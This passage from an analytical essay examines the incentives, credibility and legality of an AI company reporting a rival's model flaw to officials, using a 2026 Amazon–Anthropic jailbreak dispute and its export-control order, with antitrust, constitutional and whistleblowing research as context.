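A competitor that owns no shares in the developer has a much easier decision. Meta owned no shares in OpenAI when it wrote to California about the company, so s was zero and the letter was worth sending if Meta's competitive gain exceeded the damage to its relations with OpenAI. Even a small stake can change the decision. If a competitor expected $2 billion in extra profit from the same illustrative order and no other effects, it would gain by reporting only if it owned less than about 4% of the developer.

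The size of an investor's stake doesn't affect whether reporting pays if the investor cares only about the value of its shares. Suppose an attack using the flaw would halve the developer's value, and a report would reduce that value by 5%. Reporting then pays if it lowers the probability of the attack by more than ten percentage points. This threshold is the same for a 1% shareholder and a 20% shareholder, because the expected benefit and the loss from reporting are both proportional to the stake. Such an investor has the same interest as the developer's other shareholders. The size of the stake starts to matter when the investor also has something to gain elsewhere, for example from a competing model or from grateful officials.

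Anthropic's loss is hard to measure. Its prospectus warned of damage to its reputation and, as Business Standard reported, of similar restrictions in future. But Amazon's 14.6% stake was worth about $161 billion at the November share price, while the same percentage would have been worth $141 billion at the May valuation. Either the order did little lasting damage, or Anthropic's growth since June has hidden it.

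### When an official should believe an interested reporter

Suppose companies examine 100 suspected flaws in AI models, of which ten are serious and 90 are minor. A neutral tester reports 90% of the serious flaws and, by mistake, 10% of the minor ones. That makes nine reports of serious flaws and nine of minor ones, so an official who receives one of them should think there is a 50% chance the flaw is serious.

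A rival also reports 90% of the serious flaws, but it reports 60% of the minor ones too, because even a minor flaw can embarrass a competitor. It sends in nine serious flaws and 54 minor ones, so about 14% of its reports concern a serious flaw. The rival notices serious flaws as well as the neutral tester does, and everything it reports may be accurate, but its reports are less useful because so many concern minor flaws.

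A shareholder with no competing product might instead report too little. If it reports only half of the serious flaws and 2% of the minor ones, an official should put the chance that a reported flaw is serious at 74%. But the shareholder's silence is less reassuring, because it leaves five of the ten serious flaws unreported.

An official can improve on all these figures by checking the evidence. Suppose a government laboratory repeats each test and tries the same request on weaker models. Suppose also that it confirms 90% of the serious flaws and wrongly confirms 5% of the minor ones as serious.

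| Reporter | Serious flaws reported, of 10 | Minor flaws reported, of 90 | Chance that a reported flaw is serious | The same chance once the laboratory confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester | 9 | 9 | 50% | 95% |
| Rival | 9 | 54 | 14% | 75% |
| Shareholder | 5 | 1.8 | 74% | 98% |

Once the laboratory confirms it, the rival's report deserves more confidence than the neutral tester's unchecked report. If the laboratory fails to confirm it, the chance that the flaw is serious drops below 2%. All these rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI companies.

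The rival may also become more selective about what it reports if it knows the laboratory will check, because reporting a minor flaw would damage its credibility. If it reported 20% of minor flaws instead of 60%, the chance that a reported flaw was serious would rise from 14% to 33% before the laboratory had tested anything.

How confident an official needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the official is 14% confident that the flaw is serious, withdrawing the model makes sense only if leaving a serious flaw in place would do more than seven times as much damage as the withdrawal. At 75%, the damage has to be only a third greater than the damage from withdrawal. If a test takes a day and no attack is under way, waiting for the result is usually worthwhile.

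#### Several reports at once

Reports from several rivals are stronger evidence than a report from one, if each rival found the flaw itself. If six companies with the rival's habits independently tested the same flaw and all reported it, the chance that it was serious would be about 56%, slightly higher than after one neutral report. If five of them were repeating what the sixth had told them, the chance would stay at 14%. An official who heard from Amazon and at least five other companies in June needed to know which of them had run their own tests.

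#### Evidence that a reporter can hide but not fake

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this problem in "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986). In their model, the parties can leave out unfavourable facts, but anything they report has to be true because the decision maker can verify it. If only one party reports, a sceptical decision maker can still reach the right decision by assuming that anything left out was unfavourable, provided the decision maker knows what the party wants and what it could have shown. The party then has a reason to show everything, since holding back a mildly unfavourable fact makes the decision maker suspect a worse one.

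A sceptical official in June would have asked Amazon whether weaker models, including other companies' models, could do the same things as Fable 5. If Amazon had run those tests and withheld the results, the official should have assumed that the weaker models could. That assumption would be unfair if Amazon hadn't had time to run the tests in the two days since the release, so the official would need to ask about that too.

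Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between reporters can make up for an official's lack of expertise. If the parties have opposing interests and all know the relevant facts, any misleading omission will hurt one of them, who can then supply the missing information. Anthropic was the natural party to supply it here. It argued on the Friday that other models could find the same flaws, but published the detailed comparison only after the order. The theory assumes that both sides present their evidence before the official decides, so there is a strong reason to give a developer the report and enough time to answer it.

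#### Why biased reporters can be useful

An official who ignores rivals and relies on one impartial investigator may get evidence on only one side of the question. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why in "Advocates" (1999). In their model, the investigator's reward depends on the decision, because an employer can't easily observe the effort that goes into looking for evidence. If the investigator finds strong evidence for restricting a product and then equally strong evidence against it, the two cancel out, the official leaves things as they were, and the investigator earns no more than if the search had found nothing. An investigator who has found evidence on one side therefore has little reason to look for evidence on the other.

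When two advocates are each rewarded for winning their side of an argument, both have a reason to keep looking for evidence, although each may hide whatever helps the other. A rival can act as the advocate against an AI model and the developer as the advocate for it. The rival also pays for its own tests, which saves the government money. This arrangement works badly if the government hears only from the rival, or if the rival can present its claims as a summary that nobody can check.

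### How well the theory fits Amazon

Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw first, but Jassy then raised it with White House officials and later with Bessent. If Amazon had cared only about the value of its Anthropic shares, it would probably have stopped after telling Anthropic. Anthropic had already filed to go public, so it was a bad time for an investor to alarm the government.

One explanation is that Jassy didn't expect the order. If he thought there was a one in 20 chance of an order that would cut Anthropic's value by 5%, Amazon's expected loss on its shares was between $350 million and $570 million, depending on whether the notes count. If he put the chance at one in four, the expected loss was between $1.8 billion and $2.8 billion. Herrera and Nolan thought Jassy almost certainly knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration, which makes the lowest estimates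 harder to believe. But the government had never before limited the release of a frontier model, so even a well-informed executive had little reason to expect it to happen the next day.

Amazon's competitive gain was probably modest. A customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to OpenAI or Google as easily as to Amazon's Nova models, and Amazon lost its fee on any Fable 5 sales it would have made. Google had a stronger competitive reason to complain, because its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's for many of the same business customers. After the share sale, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic, nearly as much as Amazon.

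Jassy's reported warning about every company's models is weak evidence either for or against a plan to hurt Anthropic. Its breadth seems to count against such a plan, but a company whose own models are well behind the leaders can profit from a rule that applies only to the most capable ones. If Nova stayed below the threshold, such a rule would burden all of Amazon's strongest competitors but not Amazon's own models. Amazon would still have borne some of the burden, because it owned part of two of those competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI.

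Amazon's position as a cloud provider better explains the call. Attackers with a capable hacking model could target its customers' software, and many of those customers are public agencies. Amazon could also have lost standing with the government if it had stayed silent and officials had learned after an attack that its researchers knew about the flaw. Neither concern depends on Anthropic losing business, and both are consistent with Amazon staying out of the later negotiations. A company that wanted to keep Fable 5 off the market would have had a reason to stay involved.

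Amazon probably lost little in its relationship with Anthropic by calling the government. Even if Anthropic resents the call, it has to pay the minimum under its computing contract, and it would lose sales by leaving Amazon's marketplace. But it can still take new business elsewhere. Bishop counts more than $750 billion in Anthropic's computing deals, with more going to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon.

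At Amazon, security researchers found the flaw, other employees sell Nova, and still others probably handle the investment in Anthropic. The theory assumes that the company weighs all these interests together, but Jassy may have repeated what his security staff told him without thinking about the share price.

Amazon's record with other models would be better evidence of its motives than anything it did in June. If it tests OpenAI's models as hard as Anthropic's and reports comparable flaws in them to officials, it is unlikely to have reported Anthropic out of a wish to damage it. A company that reported flaws only in its competitors' models, and never in its own, would deserve the rival's 14%. Until someone can compare how Amazon treats different developers' models, an official has little reason to place it nearer the rival's 14% than the shareholder's 74%, and would do better to check the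 reported flaw.

### Effects on sharing and testing

Developers give outsiders early access to their models because outsiders find problems the developers miss. The June order gave developers a new reason to hesitate. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a partner's report will lead to an order that cuts the company's value by 5%, the expected cost at Anthropic's May valuation is about $480 million. The partner's testing would have to be worth more than that to justify the risk.

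The developer could respond by giving investors fewer technical details, or by choosing testers who have no competing products and few contacts in government. This would protect it from some complaints, but it would lose testers with the skill and computing power of a company like Amazon, and investors would know less about the risks of the work they were funding.

Investors and testers who are kept out before a release can still test the model afterwards, which is how Amazon's researchers found the June flaw. If they had found it a month earlier, Anthropic could have repaired it before the launch and officials would have had nothing to withdraw. A developer may therefore be safer sharing more before a release, with an agreement on how long it has to make repairs before anyone goes to the government.

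Anthropic has shown little public sign of becoming more secretive towards its partners. It has worked with Amazon and other competitors on the scale for rating jailbreaks. In November it sold $26 billion in non-voting shares to suppliers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. But a developer would have no reason to announce that it had cut back a partner's early access, so this evidence can't rule out an unannounced change.

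Anthropic also can't easily hide its business from the companies that host and sell its models. It acknowledges in the prospectus that cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms and may learn things about its operations that help their competing products. Smaller developers probably have even less bargaining power, since they need the same computers and have less to offer in return.

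Anthropic's competitors learned in June that one reported flaw could take the leading model off the market for weeks. That gives them a reason to test each other's products more closely, and they may well find dangerous flaws that the developers missed. They also have a reason to report every minor flaw to officials, as the rival does in the example above. A government office with only a few skilled testers could spend most of its time on reports that turn out not to matter.

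The risk of retaliation may hold competitors back. Any developer that reports a competitor can expect that competitor to find a jailbreak to report in return. This raises R in the inequality even for a company that has no shares in its target and no contracts with it. The leading developers could end up monitoring and reporting each other, or they could tacitly agree not to go to the government. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who sat beside Trump at the G7 meeting that June, had said nothing in public about the dispute by the time Herrera and Nolan published their account. He may have been keeping to such an agreement, though OpenAI was already gaining customers and had no need to say anything.

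## What the law allows the reporting company and the officials it calls

US antitrust law lets a company ask the government to act against a competitor, even if its only aim is to take the competitor's customers. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt long-distance truckers, and had passed off some of their publicity as the work of independent groups. The Court held that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, did not apply to the campaign. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court also protected lobbying by a union and several large coal companies, which had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage that small mines could not afford.

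*Pennington* is the closer precedent for June 2026, since Jassy also took his complaint to a cabinet secretary. It also covers joint efforts, so Amazon and the other companies that called officials could legally have planned their calls together. The doctrine would not protect an agreement to act against Anthropic in other ways, such as dropping its models from all their cloud services at once.

### The sham exception

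The protection does not cover a "sham", meaning a petition that a company uses to harm a competitor through the process itself, whatever the government decides. The Supreme Court set out a two-part test in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A judge first asks whether the lawsuit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could have expected to win. The judge considers motive only if the lawsuit was baseless, and then asks whether the company was trying to hurt its competitor through the cost and delay of litigation. In the 1993 case, film studios had sued a hotel operator that rented videodiscs to its guests, and the operator replied that the lawsuit was a sham. The studios had lost their lawsuit, but they had reasonable grounds for bringing it, so the operator's claim failed.

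Amazon would pass the first part easily. Its researchers had a real result, Anthropic accepts that the technique worked, and the government acted on the report within about a day. A court would therefore not examine Amazon's motives, however much it stood to gain.

A competitor that reported every trivial flaw would face more legal risk. In *USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council* (1994), a federal appeals court held that a long series of petitions can be a sham if the company files them without caring whether they have merit, and one or two valid complaints would not necessarily change that. This describes a developer that tries to keep a rival's safety staff constantly busy answering officials. The rival would have to prove the pattern, however, and phone calls leave little evidence.

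### Private calls and false statements

A private complaint can still be protected. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), a billboard company with more than 95% of the local market used its friendships with city officials to get an ordinance that kept a competitor out. The Supreme Court held that the lobbying was not a sham, even if the methods were improper, because the company actually wanted the ordinance. The law also requires few records of such contacts. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, for example, an employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for the company does not count as a lobbyist, which would exclude most chief executives.

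False statements get less protection, but how much less depends on where the company makes them. The Court tolerated deception in *Noerr* because it was part of a political campaign, but said in 1972 that misrepresentations to a court or an agency deciding a case do not get the same tolerance. A call to the Treasury Secretary about a dangerous product falls between lobbying and giving evidence, and courts disagree about how to treat such cases. In *Whelan v. Abell* (1995), which concerned complaints to securities regulators, the appeals court in Washington, DC held that the doctrine does not protect deliberate misrepresentation.

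Other laws apply regardless of the antitrust position. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal official is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and this can include unsworn statements made by phone. A developer can also sue for defamation. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a libel claim over letters to the president, as long as the writer had acted with malice. Nobody has shown that Amazon told officials anything false. If it left out that weaker models could do the same work, the omission would be much harder to punish than a lie, because a company usually has no duty to volunteer facts that weaken its complaint.

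### What an investor or host may have promised

Noerr-Pennington is mainly a defence against antitrust claims, so it doesn't release a company from its own contracts. An investor or cloud host normally promises to keep the developer's confidential information secret and to use it only for the deal. A tester may also promise to report flaws to the developer first, or to publish nothing without permission. Many of these contracts allow disclosures that the law requires. That exception might cover a response to a formal government demand, but it doesn't cover a voluntary warning to an official unless the contract has wider wording.

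Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a secrecy clause that would hide a crime or a serious danger to the public. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives individuals immunity from trade secret claims when they disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. This helps a company very little, because the immunity covers only individuals and a jailbreak is not in itself a violation of law.

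Amazon found the flaw by prompting a publicly available model, so it probably didn't need to use confidential information. But Anthropic's published usage policy, at least in its 2025 version, prohibited users from deliberately bypassing safeguards to get harmful output without Anthropic's permission. According to Moussouris, Amazon's paper also included tests of Mythos, which was available only to Project Glasswing partners. If those partners had promised to keep their results confidential, Amazon may have needed Anthropic's consent to show officials that part of the paper.

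Most of the terms that would settle this are not public. Amazon's lack of votes, its right to consult with Anthropic and the main financial terms are public, but accounts of the contracts filed in October do not explain what Amazon may tell a government. The reporting terms of Anthropic's HackerOne programme are also public, but Anthropic opened that programme after the June order.

#### When a share sale is near

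Anthropic had already filed confidentially to sell shares when Jassy made his call. Securities law did not prohibit the call, because warning an official about a safety flaw is neither promoting shares nor insider trading. The rules on what a company may say before a share sale are meant to prevent it from promoting the shares, and the rules on insider trading punish people who trade on secret information or pass it to someone for personal benefit.

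The legal risk comes from trading around the time of the report. A company can usually trade on its own research, but it may commit fraud if it sells shares by misusing information the developer gave it in confidence, or after officials privately tell it what they are about to do. This applied to Anthropic's shares even before they were on the stock market. Far more people have been able to buy them since November, so there is now good reason for an investor that reports Anthropic to stop trading until the matter is public. The STOCK Act of 2012 also bars federal employees from trading on non-public information they learn at work.

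### The authority behind the export order

The Commerce Department's June letter was an "is informed" letter, in which its export control agency, BIS, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, by the lawyer Brian Egan, explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to keep semiconductors and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese buyers. These letters often come before a public rule. But the June letter covered every foreign national in the world.

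According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review, Lutnick's letter cited two legal authorities. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in iTnews, reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Most likely, Lutnick made the finding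 the regulation requires but included no facts to support it.

#### Why the order reached Anthropic's own staff

Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer working in San Francisco may therefore need a licence to see technology that American colleagues can use freely. The rule exempts lawful permanent residents, so it would not have covered Anthropic's staff with green cards.

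The order's legal basis is strongest for staff who work directly on the weights. Anyone with the weights and the model's design has the whole working model, so giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that this could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the flaw. Over time, American developers could also find it hard to hire foreign talent.

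#### The objections

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 is not a "release" because ordinary users never receive the weights. They only send requests over the internet and get answers back. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but that possibility does not make object code a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should make every answer one.

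Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems, especially ones that people use only through an interface. He thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and doubted that it would survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts have treated published computer code as speech before, including in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software.

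Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it can treat something as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler replied in July that the department's export control letters need no interagency review. That answers only part of the question, because the section on emerging technology has its own requirements.

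One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued the government on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion argued that remote access is not a release, and that the model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has exempted from some sanctions. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may no longer have an order to strike down.

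#### The defence

The government's case starts from the fact that export controls have long covered software and knowledge as well as goods. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses, and so is the kind of technology the system exists to govern. The 2018 Act also expressly allows the department to impose interim controls by informing a person that they need a licence. Congress therefore authorised the use of "is informed" letters, even if it was thinking of chips when it did so.

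Rozenshtein calls the authority "facially plausible" and suggests how it might apply to ordinary users. Export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building one, that answer might be an export even though the model never left Anthropic's servers. Commerce could then argue that Anthropic's safeguards had failed, that nobody could separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones in time, and that it therefore had to stop all foreign access. This is the best defence of the order, but it depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak. It would be much weaker if, as Anthropic found, less capable models that stayed on sale produced the same answers.

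The bill the House passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access also weakens the defence, because members would have had little reason to pass it if existing law already covered such access. The order was probably lawful as applied to foreign staff who handled the weights, but its legality is doubtful for the far larger number of people who only typed questions.

### When a request becomes a threat

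Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily before they used the export law. Officials can ask a company for almost anything, but the Constitution forbids them to use threats to suppress speech they could not ban directly.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though no court had found any of the books illegal.

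The Court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association accused New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, of telling insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be unlawful if true. The test is whether someone could reasonably take the official's conduct, seen in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court discussed four factors that lower courts use to decide this.

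| Factor | Signs of coercion in the 90-minute demand | Signs against |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | A short deadline and a claim of a national security threat, with no details | Officials say they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic |
| Power over the company | Commerce could impose a licence requirement with criminal penalties, and did so that evening | Its power over remote users was doubtful |
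| The company's reaction | Senior staff spent the day negotiating | Anthropic kept Fable 5 online until the letter came |
| Mention of consequences | The White House says it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier | Anthropic's account of the call mentions no particular penalty |

The doubt about the officials' power does little to help their case, because the Rhode Island commission had no power of its own. Together, the four factors suggest that Anthropic had good reason to feel threatened.

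That assumes the deadline came before the order, as Herrera and Nolan report. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, instead describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. If so, the deadline would have been part of a formal order, and the dispute would be about whether the order was lawful. But Anthropic took more than four hours to switch off the models after the letter arrived, which fits Herrera and Nolan's sequence better.

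Anthropic would find it harder to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, because their stated concern was a flaw that might help hackers, not Anthropic's opinions. A court might treat a model's answers as speech, but it would probably still let the government act against a genuine security risk. Anthropic would need evidence that officials were punishing it for its views on autonomous weapons, surveillance or AI regulation.

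There is some evidence that the order was retaliatory. Rozenshtein quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrating it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and McSherry (2026) argue that the Pentagon's actions against the company were unconstitutional. A California court agreed in August that the Pentagon's supply chain label was retaliation. In September, however, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons in a separate case, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. Another judge might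 well defer to the Commerce Department in the same way, so although the 90-minute demand was coercive in the ordinary sense, it was probably not unlawful on the evidence now public.

Officials have since made a future claim easier to bring. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's reaction to the complaint had led to the controls. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military use, not the company's attitude. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). When officials describe export controls as a way to discipline developers, a developer can more reasonably take an informal request as a threat.

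### Notice, reasons and appeal

What a developer gets from a formal procedure depends on which one the government uses.

| Government action | Notice | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | None | None | None, though the developer can refuse |
| "Is informed" letter | Immediate effect; officials may give notice orally if a written version follows within two working days | The type of risk, without the evidence | Probably to the under secretary who runs BIS, within 45 days |
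| Refusal of an export licence | Warning of the planned refusal, with 20 days to reply | The legal basis and, where security allows, the specific concerns | To the same under secretary |
| Public rule on emerging technology | A published proposal and time for comments | A published explanation | Limited review in court |

Under the provision for oral notice, the call on 12 June might have counted as a formal step, but only if the right official had told Anthropic that it now needed a licence. Anthropic says officials simply asked it to take the models down.

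Anthropic would have received fuller reasons if it had applied for a licence and BIS had planned to refuse the application. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications, as S&P Global noted. But the normal time limit for deciding an application is 90 days, and the dispute ended in 18 days. An appeal would have gone to Kessler, who later defended the order before Congress, and the order would normally have stayed in force while he considered the appeal.

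A developer has limited grounds for challenging an export control decision in court. The 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agency decisions as arbitrary. The developer can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but that is harder to prove than that a decision was badly reasoned.

The letter from the four House members in effect lists what a better procedure would provide. They asked when officials first raised their concerns, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, who could restore access, and by what criteria. They wanted answers by 26 June. That day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks"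 and found the safeguards appropriate, so the organisations named in an annex could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic's competitors would have learned little from this second letter about how to avoid a similar order.

### The lawsuit over an agreement to slow down

Rivals can jointly ask the government for a safety rule, but they take a much greater legal risk if they agree on the rule among themselves. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok, in federal court in California. The subscribers accuse the companies of violating the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow their AI development. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of paying subscribers across the country.

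The events behind the lawsuit took place in public. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together for safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

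The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, so they have to use these statements to show an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), showing that competitors behaved alike isn't enough. Four executives who each say that slowing down would be wise may just share an opinion. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that at least three of the companies were working together, though it doesn't show whether they agreed on anything about pace.

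Noerr-Pennington does not protect an agreement of this kind. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, and that each may slow down on its own. A joint statement to the government is protected, but a court may still admit it as evidence of what the companies intended. The complaint cites a joint statement from July, in which senior staff at several labs called for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development.

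The companies cannot rely on good intentions either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since that was a question for Congress. The Justice Department has also sued over slower innovation. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers were delaying something that protected the public, whereas the AI developers say they would be protecting it, but after the engineers' case that difference may matter less than the developers hope.

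Joint work on safety standards is easier to defend. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits to buyers against its harm to competition, and a shared scale for rating jailbreaks leaves each developer free to decide what to release and when. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The process for setting a standard still has to be fair. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers had packed a private association's meeting with new members to vote down a standard that would have approved plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Many governments routinely adopted the association's standards as law, but the Court still refused to treat the vote as protected petitioning. Developers that wrote a safety standard to exclude a smaller competitor could also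 be denied that protection.

Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter saying whether it would currently challenge a plan. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance like this to a new exemption. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the developers' request for an exemption a ruse, though it supports structured safety talks. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the companies' sincerity, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has ruled out supporting an exemption.

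A narrower proposal would be more useful to companies that find flaws in each other's models. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced in July to exempt AI labs that share information about threats. The bill would make it safer for Amazon to warn every affected developer about a jailbreak, but would not let developers agree on a release date.

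Developers could also agree on how long to give each other to fix flaws before reporting them to officials. A short, published period with an exception for emergencies would probably survive a legal challenge, because it helps get flaws fixed and leaves everyone free to report them afterwards. A pact never to report each other would be very hard to defend, because it would protect the developers' sales by keeping customers and officials from learning about dangerous flaws.

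## Who reports corporate misconduct in other industries

US law allows companies to report each other, but too few cases between AI companies are known to show how often they do so or how often their reports are right. Older industries have longer records. Competitors and shareholders exposed very few of the large US corporate frauds around the turn of the century, whereas drug companies made about a quarter of the complaints about drug promotion in Britain and Sweden.

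### Who exposed large US frauds

When bad news drives down a company's share price, American law firms routinely sue it on behalf of its shareholders, so a serious fraud at a listed company almost always leads to a lawsuit. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) used these lawsuits to build a sample of alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. The researchers started with 2,171 suits and kept the 501 against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million, or that concerned misconduct by outside parties such as underwriters. After removing 14 more in which the company had probably settled only to avoid bad publicity, they had 216 cases. Most of the companies settled without admitting anything, so in law these remain allegations.

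The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who began the exposure, which was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For example, they credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower. In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152 cases.

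| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
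| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

The study puts clients and competitors in one category, which exposed 4.6% of these frauds, so competitors alone exposed at most that share. Those cases also tended to be small, with a median of $7 million in fines and settlements, compared with $34 million for all 152 cases. Weighting each case by that amount lowers the share for clients and competitors to 1.8% and raises the share for journalists to 23.5%.

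Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the study may have missed competitors who secretly tipped off a journalist or a regulator. The researchers acknowledge the same problem with secret tips from employees. They also had to infer the role of most short sellers from unusual trading before the news broke. Without those inferences, they would have credited clients or competitors with nine cases instead of seven.

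#### Information and incentives

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by what each party knows and what it gains by exposing fraud. Employees, analysts and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while shareholders and short sellers have to search for it in public accounts. In their analysis, parties without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. This gap disappeared when the researchers gave larger frauds more weight, perhaps because a large enough fraud is worth a long search.

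Financial rewards also made employees more likely to report fraud. The best evidence comes from health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. The rewards don't seem to have encouraged baseless accusations, since a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in health care than in other industries.

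The share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave them new protection from dismissal. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, but several rules changed at once, so neither change can be attributed to a single rule. Employees still had good reason to stay silent. In 82% of the cases where their names became public, they said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their jobs.

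Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within months, compared with about 15% of auditors when someone else exposed the fraud. Testers invited by an AI developer face a similar choice between exposing misconduct and keeping their relationship with the developer.

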